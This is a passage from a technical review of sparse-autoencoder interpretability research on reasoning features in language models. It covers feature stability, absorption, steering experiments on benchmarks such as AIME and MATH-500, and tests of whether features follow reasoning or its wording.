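Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest recent evidence in favour of SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 Top-K SAEs with 16,384 features each on layer 7 of GPT-2, and looked for each feature's direction in the other runs. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of those runs. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because Paulo and Belrose used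 larger dictionaries and also required the encoder weights to match.

Removing the stable features also damaged both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, a far smaller share of the features was stable. Stability can therefore distinguish trained models from random ones, which interpretability scores may fail to do. This is good evidence that SAEs find learned structure, at least in a small model.

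Stability across seeds is an imperfect measure of an SAE's quality. SAEs with an L1 penalty had more stable features than Top-K SAEs with a similar number of active features (81% against 52%), but they explained less of the variance (0.83 against 0.89). A defect encouraged by the training objective could also recur with every seed.

Unstable features can still reflect real structure in the activations. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data in 32 dimensions from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds agreed on almost all of the other 80, but each direction in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because each SAE divided the plane differently. In GPT-2, unstable features from different runs also span similar regions of the activation space. If a candidate feature has no match under a new seed, the region around it may still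 be reproducible, and a researcher could make a claim about that region instead.

### Features that change with the dictionary's size

Dictionary size is another arbitrary choice. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether some size gives a unique and complete list of features that don't break down further. They added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. For example, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. Other features made the reconstruction worse, because they duplicated something the smaller SAE already had.

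Larger dictionaries also merge properties into single features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six features can describe every coloured shape by activating two at a time. With nine features, it can give each combination its own feature and activate only one at a time, so a larger and sparser SAE may learn "blue square" and have no feature for "blue". To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts including ones related to science, fame, Germany and words that start with "E". Across the whole dictionary, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

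Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a related defect that is harder to notice. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B has a feature that is active on most words starting with "S", but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word is active instead. The "short" feature has *absorbed* the more general property. When they removed this feature, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter, but removing it had no significant effect if they first took out the part of its direction that represents "starts with S".

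Sparsity causes this whenever one property implies another. Suppose two perpendicular directions of length 1 represent "starts with S" ($p$) and the word "short" ($c$), so the activation for "short" is $p + c$. Two features can rebuild it with values of 1 each, for an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$. A single feature with direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ can rebuild it exactly with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. The reconstruction stays perfect, but the general "starts with S" feature now fires on every other word that starts with "S" and not on "short".

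Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with higher rates in wider and sparser ones. So an inactive feature isn't evidence that the model lacks the property the feature represents. For example, a general feature for reconsidering a reasoning step could be inactive on "wait" because a feature for that word had absorbed it. A researcher who removed the general feature would then see no effect on that word and could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the property.

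### The part that no feature explains

Every SAE leaves a *reconstruction error*, $\varepsilon = x - \hat{x}$. A larger dictionary reduces it only slowly. In Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, increasing the number of features from 768 to 98,304 reduced the mean squared error from 2.72 to 1.14. Part of the error in smaller SAEs comes from missing features. On text where the larger SAE's "make sure" feature was active, the smaller SAE had an error of 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. An SAE with an acceptable average error can therefore still reconstruct the text under study poorly.

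The error also affects experiments. If a researcher changes one feature and feeds the new reconstruction into the model, the model also loses everything in $\varepsilon$, and the change in output mixes the two effects. The solution is to add the error back, as Chanin and colleagues do. Changing feature $i$ from $z_i$ to $z_i'$ then gives

$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction. If the feature keeps its original value, the activation stays exactly as it was.

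### Four checks before naming a feature

1. *A second seed.* Train another SAE with the same settings and look for a feature with a similar direction that is active on the same text. One match is weak evidence, since a feature that reappears only half the time would pass half the time, so several seeds are better. Published SAEs may not help here. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind initialised every SAE in its widely used Gemma Scope collection from the same seed.

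2. *A second width.* Find the nearest features in a smaller and a larger dictionary, and see whether the candidate splits, merges with something else or disappears. To look for absorption, train a simple classifier for the property on the raw activations. Then collect the cases where the classifier detects the property but the feature is inactive, and test which other features affect the output there.

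3. *A random baseline.* Repeat the whole search on a frozen-decoder SAE and on an SAE trained on a randomly initialised copy of the model. If the original search picked the best of 70,000 features, the baseline search must have the same choice. The random model is useful only for claims about when features are active, because it has no reasoning behaviour to change. Tests that intervene on the model need the frozen decoder.

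4. *The error term.* Measure the reconstruction error on the reasoning text itself, not just on general text, and keep the error in place during every intervention. Then patch the error alone from one run into another. If this also changes the answer, the dictionary is missing some of the information that the answer depends on, and a claim about its features can't be the whole explanation.

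## Selecting and steering candidate reasoning features

An SAE has tens of thousands of features, so a researcher looking for reasoning needs a rule for picking a few to study. One common rule ranks features by how much more active they are on reasoning text than on other text. Another ranks them by how active they are around words such as "wait" and "maybe". A feature picked by such a rule is a *candidate reasoning feature* until it passes further tests. Researchers often then steer the candidates, increasing a feature's activation to see whether this changes what the model writes or how many problems it solves.

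### Ranking by the difference between two kinds of text

Ma and colleagues compared two collections of written reasoning with ordinary web text. One collection contains hard maths problems with chains of thought, and the other contains general questions answered step by step. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them into pieces of 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. They then ranked the features by Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of how far apart two groups are:

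$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_{\mathrm{R}} - \bar{a}_{\mathrm{NR}}}{s_{\mathrm{pooled}}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\mathrm{R}}$ and $\bar{a}_{\mathrm{NR}}$ are the feature's averages on reasoning and non-reasoning text, and $s_{\mathrm{pooled}}$ is the standard deviation within the groups. Suppose a feature's highest activations are 2, 4 and 6 on three reasoning texts and 0, 2 and 4 on three non-reasoning texts. The averages are 4 and 2, and the standard deviation within each group is 2, so $d = (4-2)/2 = 1$.

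A $d$ of 1 leaves a lot of overlap between the two groups. If both follow a normal distribution, a random reasoning text has a higher activation than a random text from the other group about 76% of the time. Ma and colleagues kept the 100 features with the highest $d$ for each model, layer and reasoning collection. The average $d$ of these features ranged from 0.675 to 1.043, which corresponds to 68–77% on the same assumption.

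Chance can't explain values this high. With 1,000 texts in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.045, so if none of the 16,384 features really differed between the groups, the highest $d$ would be only about 0.2. But the groups differ in much more than reasoning. A maths solution and a web page have different subjects, symbols and stock phrases, and a feature for any of these can get a high $d$. Taking the highest activation in each text makes this worse, because a feature that is active on a single "wait" can score as well as one that is active throughout a derivation.

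Comparing texts on the same problem removes some of these differences. In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 describe the solution to each of 100 maths problems once in words and once in symbols. They ranked features by the absolute difference in average activation between the two versions. As intended, this removes features for commas and other things the versions share. But the versions also share the reasoning, so a feature that tracked the reasoning would be about equally active on both and get a low rank. The method favours features tied to one way of writing, such as one for "numeric expressions and mathematical components".

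### Ranking by activity around reasoning words

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, start from a list of ten words. They studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on text from its much larger model R1. To build the list, they looked for words that appear far more often in R1's text than in reference solutions to the same problems, removed those that are very common in books, and picked ten of the rest by hand. Khamadeev and Galichin (2025), in *Reasoning-related features discovered in large language models*, give "wait", "maybe", "alternatively" and "however" as examples of the words they had in mind.

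Each feature then gets a ReasonScore:

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu(i, D_{\mathrm{R}})}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\mathrm{R}})} \cdot H_i^{\alpha} \;-\; \frac{\mu(i, D_{\neg\mathrm{R}})}{\sum_j \mu(j, D_{\neg\mathrm{R}})}$$

- $D_{\mathrm{R}}$ contains the activations near the ten words, in a window from two tokens before each word to three tokens after it. $D_{\neg\mathrm{R}}$ contains all the others.
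- $\mu(i, D)$ is feature $i$'s average activation on $D$. Dividing by the sum over all features turns it into the feature's share of the total.
- $H_i$ is an entropy that measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words. If $p_i(r)$ is the share that falls near word $r$, then $H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10}\sum_r p_i(r)\log p_i(r)$. It is 1 for a perfectly even spread and 0 if all the activity is near one word.
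- $\alpha$ sets how much an uneven spread costs. Galichin and colleagues use 0.7.

A feature might account for 0.20% of all activation near the ten words and 0.05% elsewhere. If its activity is spread evenly over the ten words, its score is $0.0020 - 0.0005 = 0.0015$. If its activity is split evenly between two of them, $H_i$ is 0.30, $H_i^{0.7}$ is 0.43, and the score falls to about 0.0004. If its activity is all near one word, the score is −0.0005.

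The entropy factor therefore screens out a feature that detects only "wait", but not one that detects hesitant wording in general, which would be active on most of the ten words and score very well.

The last term also disadvantages the kind of feature that Ma and colleagues' criteria require. Suppose a feature is active whenever the model re-checks a step. If the model writes "wait, is that right?", the activity raises the feature's score. If it writes "substituting back gives 12", with none of the ten words nearby, the same activity lowers the score. A feature that tracks the words will therefore tend to score higher than one that tracks re-checking however the model phrases it. The score is based on the assumption that these words mark moments of reasoning, so a high score can't be evidence that they do. Galichin and colleagues report ablation experiments in which the words matter for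 the model's reasoning, but that is a finding about the words rather than about any feature.

### What happened when Galichin and colleagues steered the features

They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on layer 19 of the model. It explains 84.2% of the variance with about 85 features active at a time. They scored the features on 10 million tokens of reasoning text and kept the top 0.3%, which left 200. They inspected those by hand and kept 46. To qualify, a feature had to activate reliably when some concept was present, activate across different reasoning tasks, and raise the logits of tokens that fit a reasoning process. They sorted the 46 features into uncertainty, exploration and reflection.

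To steer, they replaced each activation $x$ during generation with

$$x' = x + \gamma f_{\max} u$$

where $u$ is the feature's direction, $f_{\max}$ is its highest activation in a sample of reasoning text, and $\gamma$ is the strength. They used $\gamma = 2$, which adds twice the highest value they had observed. This is far outside the feature's usual range, so the result says little about what the feature does at ordinary levels.

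They tested all 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and kept the nine that helped most, plus one that shortened the model's reasoning. They then tested these ten again on MATH-500, as well as on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 (a US mathematics competition) and the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. The table shows the seven features they report, with the accuracy of a majority vote over four answers and the average length in thousands of tokens.

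| Feature | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Length, AIME | Length, MATH-500 | Length, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 12.4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 12.0 | 3.6 | 7.5 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 25953 | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 12.8 | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 14.7 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| 46691 | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 14.0 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
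| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 14.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 11.1 | 3.4 | 6.7 |

Feature 61104 raised the AIME score to 66.7%, but on 30 problems this is a rise from 16 solved to 20. Four of the seven features solved just one more problem each. Even if feature 61104 kept all 16 original successes and added four, a sign test gives a p-value of 0.125, before correcting for the ten features tried.

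The MATH-500 gains have a different weakness, since Galichin and colleagues chose both the features and the steering strength on that benchmark. In the first round, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least 0.5 points, 29 had little effect or lowered it by up to 2 points, and 8 lowered it by up to 4. A model that samples its answers can score differently from run to run. If this variation has a standard deviation of about three problems in 500, around a fifth of features with no effect would appear to gain at least 0.5 points, which is about the same share as the 9 of 46 that did.

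AIME and GPQA were not used to select the features, so they are fairer tests. Six of the seven features beat the unsteered model on both, which is the best evidence in the table. However, all the features are compared with the same unsteered score on each benchmark, so a score that was low by chance would make them all look good. The table also leaves out three of the ten features tested.

The abstract reports that steering raises accuracy by 2.2% and makes the reasoning 20.5% longer, but these MATH-500 figures come from different features. Steering feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 points with only 5% more text, while steering feature 16778 produced 20.5% more text and a gain of 0.8 points. Steering the feature with the best AIME score shortened the model's reasoning on that benchmark from 12,400 tokens to 12,000. So the table doesn't support the simple explanation that the features improve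 accuracy by making the model think for longer.

The conference paper also reports no runs with random features or random directions at the same strength. These controls matter because even noise can make a reasoning model reconsider more. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the activations of the same model and noticed that it wrote "wait" more often while staying coherent. They found that their steering vector had a much larger effect than the noise. The table has no comparison of this kind.

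### When steering lowers accuracy

In a smaller test with the same formula and strength, Ma and colleagues steered the three features with the highest $d$ in layer 22 of Google's Gemma-3-12B-Instruct.

| Feature | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, although Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal in their abstract. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score well below that suggests that steering often stopped the model from giving a usable answer. This is evidence that the steering was too strong for this model, but it is little evidence about whether the features are involved in reasoning. Ma and colleagues tried only one steering strength, whereas Galichin and colleagues had tuned the strength for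 their model.

Lower accuracy under steering would be weak evidence against a reasoning feature. Steering pushes in the same direction at every token of every problem. A feature that signaled "this step contains an error" would be useful because it is usually off, and switching it on permanently could easily ruin the model's answers. Amplifying the Texas features on every question would also do harm, although they represent a real intermediate result on the Dallas question. Constant steering is better suited to general tendencies, such as checking more often, than to the contents of a particular derivation. Ma and colleagues treat the experiment as supplementary and say that accuracy under steering isn't a reliable sign of whether a feature encodes reasoning.

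### Steering the reasoning or steering the words

Much simpler interventions than steering a feature can also raise benchmark scores. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues made a model continue its reasoning by appending the word "Wait" when it was about to stop. A feature that only makes the model write "wait" could raise scores in the same way.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, looked for features that would make a model adopt a chosen strategy, such as backtracking or checking a result by another method. They first kept the features whose directions most raise the logits of words typical of the strategy, which reduced tens of thousands of features to fewer than 100. They then steered with each of these on 50 validation examples and kept the most effective one. On new AIME examples, language-model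 judges found the strategy more evident in the steered text than in the unsteered text in 76% of cases, averaged over five strategies and two models. The figure was 41% when they raised the logits of the keywords directly and 43% when they inserted a written instruction.

So the features do more than promote a short list of keywords. But Fang and colleagues trained their SAEs on the last layer of each model, and changing that layer's output directly affects only the scores for the next token, because later positions don't take it as input. Any further effect must come from the text the model then writes. The features probably beat the keyword method because they favour a range of suitable words and phrases. Fang and colleagues also report that redirecting faulty solutions in this way raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, which suggests that changing a model's choice of words can be enough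 to make it solve more problems.

Steering deeper in the network leaves more room to affect the computation, but many studies still measure only the text. In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label sentences in the output of three distilled R1 models with behaviours such as backtracking and expressing uncertainty. For each label, they averaged the activations on those passages, subtracted the overall average, and used the difference as a steering vector. On 50 new tasks, adding the vector generally made the labelled behaviour more common and subtracting it made it less common. Effects in both directions are good evidence that the vectors influence the behaviour. But the study measures what GPT-4o recognises as backtracking in the text, which doesn't tell us whether the model has found a mistake or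 is only writing as if it had.

Li and colleagues found that steering changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.8 percentage points across three models and four sets of maths problems. The largest gain was on MATHOAI, the set from which they had drawn the 100 problems used to find the features. They tested only 300 GSM8K problems, so a 3-point gain there means nine more correct answers.

Steering also lengthened the answers, but the measurement used the quarter of questions whose original answers were shortest. Answers picked for being short tend to get longer after almost any change.

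Li and colleagues also derived a second steering direction directly from the activations, without an SAE. On the distilled R1 model, it matched or beat the SAE feature on three of the four sets and was 0.4 points behind on the fourth. This weakens the case for the SAE features in particular, because the gain doesn't depend on having found the right SAE feature.

### Does the base model already have these directions?

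Galichin and colleagues argue that their features appear only once a model has learned to reason. To test this, they trained an SAE on activations from the original Llama-3.1-8B (the *base model*) as it processed general text. They then continued training it with the reasoning model, reasoning text, or both in turn. They counted a feature as present if any direction in the new dictionary had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it.

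| Model | Text | Present, of the 46 | Present, of the 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | General | 0% | 6% |
| Reasoning | General | 0% | 9% |
| Base | Reasoning | 4% | 17% |
| Reasoning (SAE previously on base model, reasoning text) | Reasoning | 60% | 78% |
| Reasoning (SAE previously on reasoning model, general text) | Reasoning | 51% | 73% |

The two rows with general text are hard to interpret, because an SAE is unlikely to learn features for a kind of writing that is rare in its training data. In the more informative third row, the base model processes the same kind of reasoning text, with the same words, and only 4% of the features appear. A base model should be able to detect the word "wait" as well as a reasoning model can, so the low figure is some evidence that the 46 features aren't all simple word detectors.

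This result is weaker evidence that the base model lacks these directions. Even with the right model and the right text, 40% or more of the features failed to reappear, so the method misses many that should be there. As with dictionaries trained from different seeds, a missing dictionary entry doesn't mean the direction is missing from the model. Training can also rotate a direction without removing it, as Galichin and colleagues acknowledge.

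Ward and colleagues looked for such a direction in the same pair of models without using an SAE. They ran both models on the same reasoning traces, averaged the layer 10 activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the text backtracks, and subtracted the average over all the traces. The vectors from the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. This would barely pass the 0.7 threshold, so with a slightly less accurate estimate, the same direction would have counted as absent. However, Galichin and colleagues worked at layer 19, where the similarity may differ.

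The vector from the base model made the reasoning model write "wait" and "hmm" about as often as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. Ward and colleagues conclude that training repurposed a direction the model already had. This could also reconcile the two studies, since training may have changed the direction's effect on the output without creating the direction.

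The backtracking vector doesn't directly raise the logits of "wait" or "but", so it probably works through the later layers. It is also present throughout the model's ordinary reasoning, including many places where no backtracking follows, so its presence doesn't predict backtracking well even though adding it causes backtracking. A search based on activity near reasoning words could easily miss a direction like this.

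*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that base models already have reasoning abilities. It describes a hybrid in which the base model generates the text and the reasoning model determines when to steer it. When both models predict the same next token, the hybrid outputs that token. When their predictions differ, an SAE with only 5 to 15 features classifies the reasoning model's activation as one kind of step, such as verifying a result. The hybrid then adds a vector for that kind of step to the base model's activations.

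For four models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrid closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model while steering only about 5–12% of tokens. For four models trained to imitate R1's text, it closed 11%. On two of the reinforcement-learning models, replacing the vectors with random ones of the same size lowered the score below the base model's, so the directions matter. Choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20–28% of the gap.

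These results still don't show that base models can reason on their own with the right steering vectors. The hybrid uses the reasoning model at every token, and Venhoff and colleagues trained the vectors to reproduce that model's next tokens. The size of the gap is also uncertain. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored slightly lower than the 7-billion-parameter one on all three benchmarks, which suggests the base scores partly reflect problems such as badly formatted or unfinished answers. Steering might fix some of these problems without improving the reasoning.

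The hybrid closed almost none of the gap (between −5.5% and 1.2%) for Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, the pair used in the other two studies. This fits with Ward and colleagues' failure to make the base model backtrack. Imitating R1 may have given the distilled model new mechanisms, or, as Venhoff and colleagues note, their method of training vectors may not have been good enough to find mechanisms the base model already had.

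### What a gain from steering can establish

Steering a candidate feature can help a model solve more problems even if the feature doesn't represent any reasoning. This could happen for several reasons, and each can be tested with its own control experiment.

| Possible explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The best of many features was lucky | Choose the feature and strength on one set of problems, score on another, and repeat the unsteered run |
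| Any disturbance of this size helps | Steer random directions and randomly chosen features at the same strength |
| Longer answers help | Let the unsteered model write for as long |
| The added words help | Insert the same words, or raise their logits, without steering |

Random directions are the most common of these controls in the work above and the easiest to pass. A random direction rarely corresponds to anything the model uses, so even a feature for hesitant wording would easily beat it. The last control is harder because the steered model has to outperform a baseline whose text contains the cue words as often as the steered text does.

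A gain that survives all four tests supports the claim that the feature influences performance at that strength and on that kind of problem. It doesn't show that the feature is where the model reasons, because quite different directions can give similar gains. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors at single layers and found that many layers recovered a substantial part of the gain from full fine-tuning. But when the change caused by an early layer's vector reached later layers, it was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained there.

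A gain in problems solved also doesn't support a claim about content because, unlike "Sacramento" in the Dallas example, it isn't a specific answer that follows from a specific intermediate result.

Steering a feature upwards can't show that the model relies on that feature when it isn't being steered. Testing this requires suppressing the feature where it is naturally active and seeing whether the model re-checks its work less, or makes more mistakes, than when an equally active feature is suppressed. Galichin and colleagues also steered their 46 features downwards, but they used those runs only to have GPT-4o describe how the text changed. All their accuracy results come from steering upwards.

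## Testing whether a feature follows reasoning or its wording

Besides steering a feature to see how the text changes, researchers can edit the text and measure how the feature's activation changes. If a feature tracks reasoning, inserting cue words into an ordinary passage shouldn't activate it, and rewording a derivation shouldn't deactivate it. Ma and colleagues tested both predictions on candidate reasoning features from six language models.

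### Inserting the words that activate a feature

They began with the 100 features that differed most between reasoning text and ordinary text, for a given model, layer and collection of reasoning. The first test then has four steps:

1. *Find the words.* Average the feature's activation over every occurrence of each token in the reasoning text, and rank the tokens by this average. Do the same for sequences of two and three tokens.
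2. *Insert them.* Take 500 passages of ordinary text, each 64 tokens long, and add a few of the top-ranked tokens or sequences. Ma and colleagues did this in eight ways. The simplest puts three tokens at the start of the passage. Others scatter the tokens, swap them for random words, or insert whole sequences.
3. *Measure the shift.* Record the feature's highest activation in each altered passage and compare these values with those from 500 unaltered passages, again using Cohen's $d$.
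4. *Classify the feature.* Keep the largest $d$ from the eight methods and sort the feature by its size.

A $d$ of 0.8 or more counts as a large effect, and a $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5 counts as small. The table gives the four classes and the totals for the 14 main configurations, each a combination of one model, one layer and one reasoning collection. The third column shows how often a random altered passage would have a higher activation than a random unaltered one if both groups followed a normal distribution.

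| Class | $d$ | Altered passage higher | Candidates, of 1,400 | Range per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% or more | 614 | 23–66 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64–71% | 167 | 6–16 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56–64% | 255 | 14–25 |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | Below 56% | 364 | 10–55 |

Ma and colleagues report in their abstract that 45–90% of candidate features respond to inserted words across 22 configurations. That range includes weakly token-driven features, on which the words have little effect. The effect is large for 23–66% of candidates, depending on the configuration, and for 44% overall. In an earlier version of the paper, from January 2026, the 45–90% range was 59–94%, across 20 configurations.

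The small effects are probably real. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of $d$ is about 0.06, so a feature unaffected by the inserted words would reach 0.2 by chance less than 1% of the time, even with eight tries. But a feature with a $d$ of 0.2 responds only weakly to those words, so labeling it "responds to injection" doesn't mean that a few words explain its activation.

The 45–90% range also covers only the 14 main configurations, which use Google's Gemma 3 models and the distilled R1 model. In the other eight, the share of candidates that responded ranges from 43% to 96%. The highest values come from two alternative ways of ranking features, both tried on a configuration where 90% of the candidates had already responded. The lowest come from the older Gemma 2 models. In Gemma-2-2B, only 3 of 200 candidates showed a large effect, and the average $d$ was 0.28 on one reasoning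 collection and 0.21 on the other. So the result depends heavily on the model or its SAE.

For one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct with maths problems, Ma and colleagues also compare the activations with those on real reasoning text. Average activation across features was 417 on unaltered passages, 550 after injection and 558 on reasoning text. They conclude that injection raises activation to the level seen in genuine reasoning. The medians are 26, 68 and 144, so by that measure injection closes only about a third of the gap. A few features with very high activations probably dominate the averages. This configuration also has the most context-dependent features, 55 in 100, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that three words reproduce the effect of reasoning in general.

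Even a large effect leaves two gaps in the evidence. The baseline is the unaltered passage, so part of the shift could come from interrupting the text with any three stray words. Prepending tokens was the most effective method for about 70% of the features in the Gemma-3-12B configuration, and prepending random tokens would show how much of that effect depends on which tokens are used. Injection also shows that certain words are enough to raise a feature's activation, but other things might raise it too. A feature that combined evidence from the wording and the logic would also respond to injection. It would fail Ma and colleagues' definition of a genuine reasoning feature, but it would be wrong to call it a word detector.

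Like the injection results, the distribution of activation across tokens suggests that many candidates depend on particular words. Depending on the configuration, between 30 and 78 of the 100 candidates got more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens.

### Counterexamples written by a language model

The 364 context-dependent features survived the first test, but they could still be tracking something other than reasoning, such as a formal tone or a type of sentence. To check, Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google. Gemini received the feature's top tokens and several passages that strongly activate it, with the activation at each token. It proposed a hypothesis about what the feature detects, and then wrote two kinds of text:

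- *False positives* fit the hypothesis but contain no reasoning. One counts if the feature's highest activation on it exceeds half of the feature's peak on the reasoning text.
- *False negatives* are paraphrases of the passages that activate the feature most, with the meaning kept and the wording changed. One counts if the feature's highest activation falls below 5% of the peak.

For a feature that peaks at 600, a false positive must exceed 300, and a false negative must stay under 30. Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped once it had three valid examples of each. It then gave a final verdict on the feature.

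Ma and colleagues ran this on up to 20 features per configuration, covering 248 of the 364 context-dependent features in the main configurations. They did not test the other 116. Gemini classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features, and it classified 236 as confounds with high confidence. It also rejected all 126 features tested in the other eight configurations.

Ma and colleagues publish sample counterexamples for all 20 features from one configuration, layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B-Instruct with general questions. Three of them illustrate the range.

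| Feature | Gemini's description | Text meant to contain no reasoning, feature active | Paraphrased reasoning, feature inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4010 | The "I" in "First, I need to" | "First, I need to wipe the table." | "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally." |
| 444 | Nouns such as "process", "problem" and "topic" | "The editor circled the sentence in red." | "Because of the zeros, I need to borrow." |
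| 14872 | A speaker stating the next step, as in "I need" or "I should" | "First, I need to determine if the car tires are properly inflated." | "17 over 2 makes 8, leaving 1 behind." |

The evidence that feature 4010 follows wording rather than reasoning is very strong. According to Gemini's description, its activation is about 677 on text about planning a calculation and on text about wiping a table when both open with the same phrase. Feature 444 also clearly fails the test, because it is off on a paraphrase that still works through subtracting 27 from 100 and explains why borrowing is needed.

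The evidence on feature 14872 is less clear. The passage about tyres goes on to describe looking up the recommended pressure and working out which tyre is low. Most people would call that practical reasoning, and Ma and colleagues' definition of reasoning includes deliberative planning. So this counterexample shows that the feature isn't specific to mathematics, but it doesn't show that the feature is active without reasoning. The paraphrase is better evidence, since it reaches the same answer to the same division problem.

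Some paraphrases have the opposite problem and lose the reasoning they should preserve. Feature 491 is active on a passage in which the writer plans an answer about AI ethics and decides to consider the training data first. One supposed paraphrase of the passage is "Ethical risks in AI development are most prominent in the data collection phase". This keeps the topic but drops the planning, so a feature that tracked planning should be inactive on it.

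### Why a sparse dictionary could favour cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this pattern. The argument extends the earlier example, with a cue along one direction and reasoning-related variation spread over 100 others, to any number of directions:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

$a$ is the strength of the cue and $v_1$ is its direction. The vector $g$ is random, with an average squared length of 1 spread evenly over $m$ directions that are perpendicular to each other and to $v_1$, and $b$ sets the size of the variation.

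As before, an L1 penalty of $\lambda$ cuts every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and removes the smaller ones, so the cue keeps $a - \lambda/2$ however large $m$ is. The variation has $m$ coordinates with a typical size of $b/\sqrt{m}$, and once this falls well below $\lambda/2$, the code removes nearly all of them. The theorem puts a limit on how much squared length, or *energy*, the code recovers from the variation on average:

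$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_{\mathrm{variation}} \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; b^2\,\frac{2\phi(u)}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

where $\phi(u) = e^{-u^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the height of the standard normal curve. The quantity $u$ compares the cut-off, $\lambda/2$, with the typical size of a coordinate. The table shows the result for $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$. Its last column uses an exact formula from the proof, which gives much lower values than the limit itself.

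| Directions, $m$ | Typical coordinate | $u$ | Limit on recovered energy | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 4 | 0.00007 | 0.000006 |

A cue of size 1 keeps 0.9 of its size, and therefore 0.81 of its energy, in all three rows. The variation started with the same energy as the cue but keeps almost none of it at 1,600 directions.

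Top-K SAEs have no penalty that shrinks the coordinates, but they can keep only $K$ of them. Ma and colleagues show that the recovered share of the variation is then at most $\frac{K}{m}(2\ln(2m) + 2)$, where $m$ is the number of directions. With $K = 32$ and 1,600 directions, this limit is 36%, so the loss could be much smaller. With 100 directions, the formula gives a number above 1, so it places no limit on the recovered share.

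The argument depends on Ma and colleagues' assumption that the cue lies along one direction while reasoning-related variation fills many. They don't measure either in a real model, and the algebra doesn't distinguish reasoning from wording. If a model marked every re-check with the same direction at a strength of 1, the theorem would imply that the sparse code preserves that direction, just as it preserves the cue. If the model instead represented hesitant wording in hundreds of different ways, the sparse code would lose most of that wording.

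The theorem also assumes a fixed dictionary with perpendicular directions. A real SAE learns its directions, has far more of them than the activation has dimensions, and could give a common combination its own feature. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis isn't a full account of how SAEs train. The analysis explains how an SAE could keep the cues and lose the reasoning, so evidence that SAEs do this has to come from the experiments.

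### Could any feature have passed?

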